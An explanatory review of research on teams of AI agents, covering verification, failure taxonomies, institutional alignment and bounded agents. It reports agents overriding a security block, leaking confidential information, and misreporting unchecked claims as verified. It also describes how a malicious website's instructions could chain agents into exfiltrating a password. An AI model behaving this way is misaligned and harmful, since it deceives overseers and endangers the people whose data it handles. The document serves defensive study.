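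A role probably matters more when it changes what an agent does or sees, and not just how its instructions describe it. Anthropic's agents gained little from titles such as "artistic director". *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divided work on security protocols among an agent that modelled the protocol, an agent that wrote the properties to prove, and an arbiter that wrote nothing. The arbiter read the results of a formal proof program and decided which agent should fix what. When the researchers removed it, the scores for properties and verification fell to zero on the five protocols they tested. Removing the arbiter also stopped the program's results from reaching the other agents, so the test does not show that teams generally need one.

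### Checks that somebody has to make

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They made checks only when the procedure required them, and no agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One agent accepted another's quotations from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

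A checker that notices a problem also needs the authority to stop the work, or a rule that stops it automatically. In one software team, the security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. In a sealed-bid auction, by contrast, deceptive buyers gained nothing because the rules always gave the item to the highest authorised bid.

A checker also needs to make different mistakes from the author. Suppose that an author is wrong on 20 percent of tasks and that a checker independently misses a fifth of the errors. Only 4 percent of the results then contain an error that got through. But if the checker is a copy of the author that shares half of its errors and misses all of those, the figure is 10 + 2 = 12 percent. A proof program or a test on real data avoids this problem, which may be why teams benefit most clearly from checks of that kind. (An orchestrator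 that reviews other agents' work, as in Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, may share their errors.)

A good result can hide an agent's poor conduct. In one dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information, and scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating each agent separately, by how well it serves the interests of whoever it represents.

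### Naming what went wrong

To choose a remedy, a developer first has to know what failed. MAST, a taxonomy from the University of California, Berkeley (2025), lists 14 ways in which AI teams fail. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts derived the list from records of teams at work, and a language model can then label new records. The failures fall into three groups:

- The design of the system is at fault, as when an agent ignores the task's instructions.
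- The agents are at cross purposes. One may withhold information, ignore a colleague or fail to ask about an unclear request.
- Checking fails. The team stops too early, or a checker approves a wrong result.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that checking failures strongly predicted task failure. This supports the case for better checks, but some of the link is automatic, because a checker can wrongly approve a result only if the result is wrong.

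In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75 percent of failures were silent, meaning that the team finished without an error message but gave a wrong answer. AI judges that saw the same answers also disagreed about what had caused the failures, so an automatic label is useful for starting an investigation but doesn't establish the cause.

Later research, described in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, tries to find which agent caused a failure and at which step. Other researchers have extended the list of failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues name 20 for agents that represent different parties, including leaking secrets and filing a report before a colleague has replied. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers discussions that last several rounds and allows one failure to have several causes. But it examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Successful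 teams may make many of the same mistakes, so the study cannot show which mistakes matter most.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that developers may be able to predict a team's failures from its design. In its case studies, a team whose members criticised each other abandoned a correct minority view, while a team that worked in sequence gave a confident forecast because later agents never checked the earlier evidence. A third failure did not fit any MAST category cleanly. The examples are plausible but too few to establish a general rule.

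### Will intelligence grow from societies of agents?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect rules between agents to matter far more in future. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and law. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy his accounts helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from large societies of people and AI agents, not from a single vast mind.

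They also propose "institutional alignment". They argue that training each agent to behave well will not be enough when there are billions of them, and that societies of agents will need equivalents of courts and markets. These would have roles that any suitable agent can fill, just as different people can serve as judge. Some AI systems would check others. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination.

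Part of their evidence comes from single models. They report that models that reason at length often simulate a debate between several points of view, and that strengthening this debate makes the models more accurate. This supports the value of disagreement but does not show that it requires separate agents. If one model can hold the debate alone, a developer may need fewer agents, which would fit Han's finding that a strong model can take over the work of a rule.

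The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and suggests that the two might now roughly balance. In that case, societies of agents would not get much further than people have. He mentions the diminishing returns from academic science as one sign of this balance. That example is weak, because returns would also diminish if scientists had solved the easier problems first.

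Holme does not claim to know which force will win. He thinks researchers should find out before going further and stop arguing from analogies with human society, which he admits he does too. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with an interest in them, and three members of a Google research team wrote the *Science* essay. His caution about analogies seems right. Courts and markets show that institutions can make groups more capable, but researchers need experiments to find out which ones do this for AI agents.

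### Building able systems from limited agents

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should deliberately limit individual agents and get broad ability from how they work together. A bounded agent might have little memory, few tools or access to only one kind of data. It can still be good at its own job, just as a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but cannot prove a theorem.

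The main reason to divide powers among several agents is safety. An assistant that can read private email, read unknown websites and send messages is dangerous, because a malicious website could instruct it to send the email to a stranger. Hyland and colleagues would give these powers to separate agents. They also argue that giving agents narrow jobs makes it easier to test them, trace a failure to the one responsible, and keep power from collecting in one place. The drawback is less general ability for the same amount of computing.

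They discuss several objections:

- **The whole may be unpredictable.** They answer that people can read messages between agents more easily than the internal workings of a large model.
- **Some tasks need general ability**, such as open-ended research. They would allow more general agents for these, but only where needed.
- **Useful and dangerous abilities overlap.** An agent that plans well can plan harm. They would separate planning from acting and require approval in between.
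- **The agent in charge may become too powerful.** An orchestrator that sees everything and controls everyone would bring back the original danger, so they would limit it too, or divide its job.

The first objection is another case of the fallacy of composition, this time about safety. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a system can fail in ways its agents do not. Suppose one agent reads email, a second reads websites and a third sends messages. No single agent has all the abilities an attacker needs, but the team does. Instructions on a malicious website could make the second agent ask the first for a password, and the third could then send the reply to an outside address.

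Limits on each agent therefore require limits on what the agents may tell each other. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often pasted whole files into messages when a single fact would have been enough. A stricter rule might let the email agent answer only "yes" or "no" to a fixed set of questions. This would prevent the password theft, but it would also stop the agent from mentioning an important fact nobody had thought to ask about.
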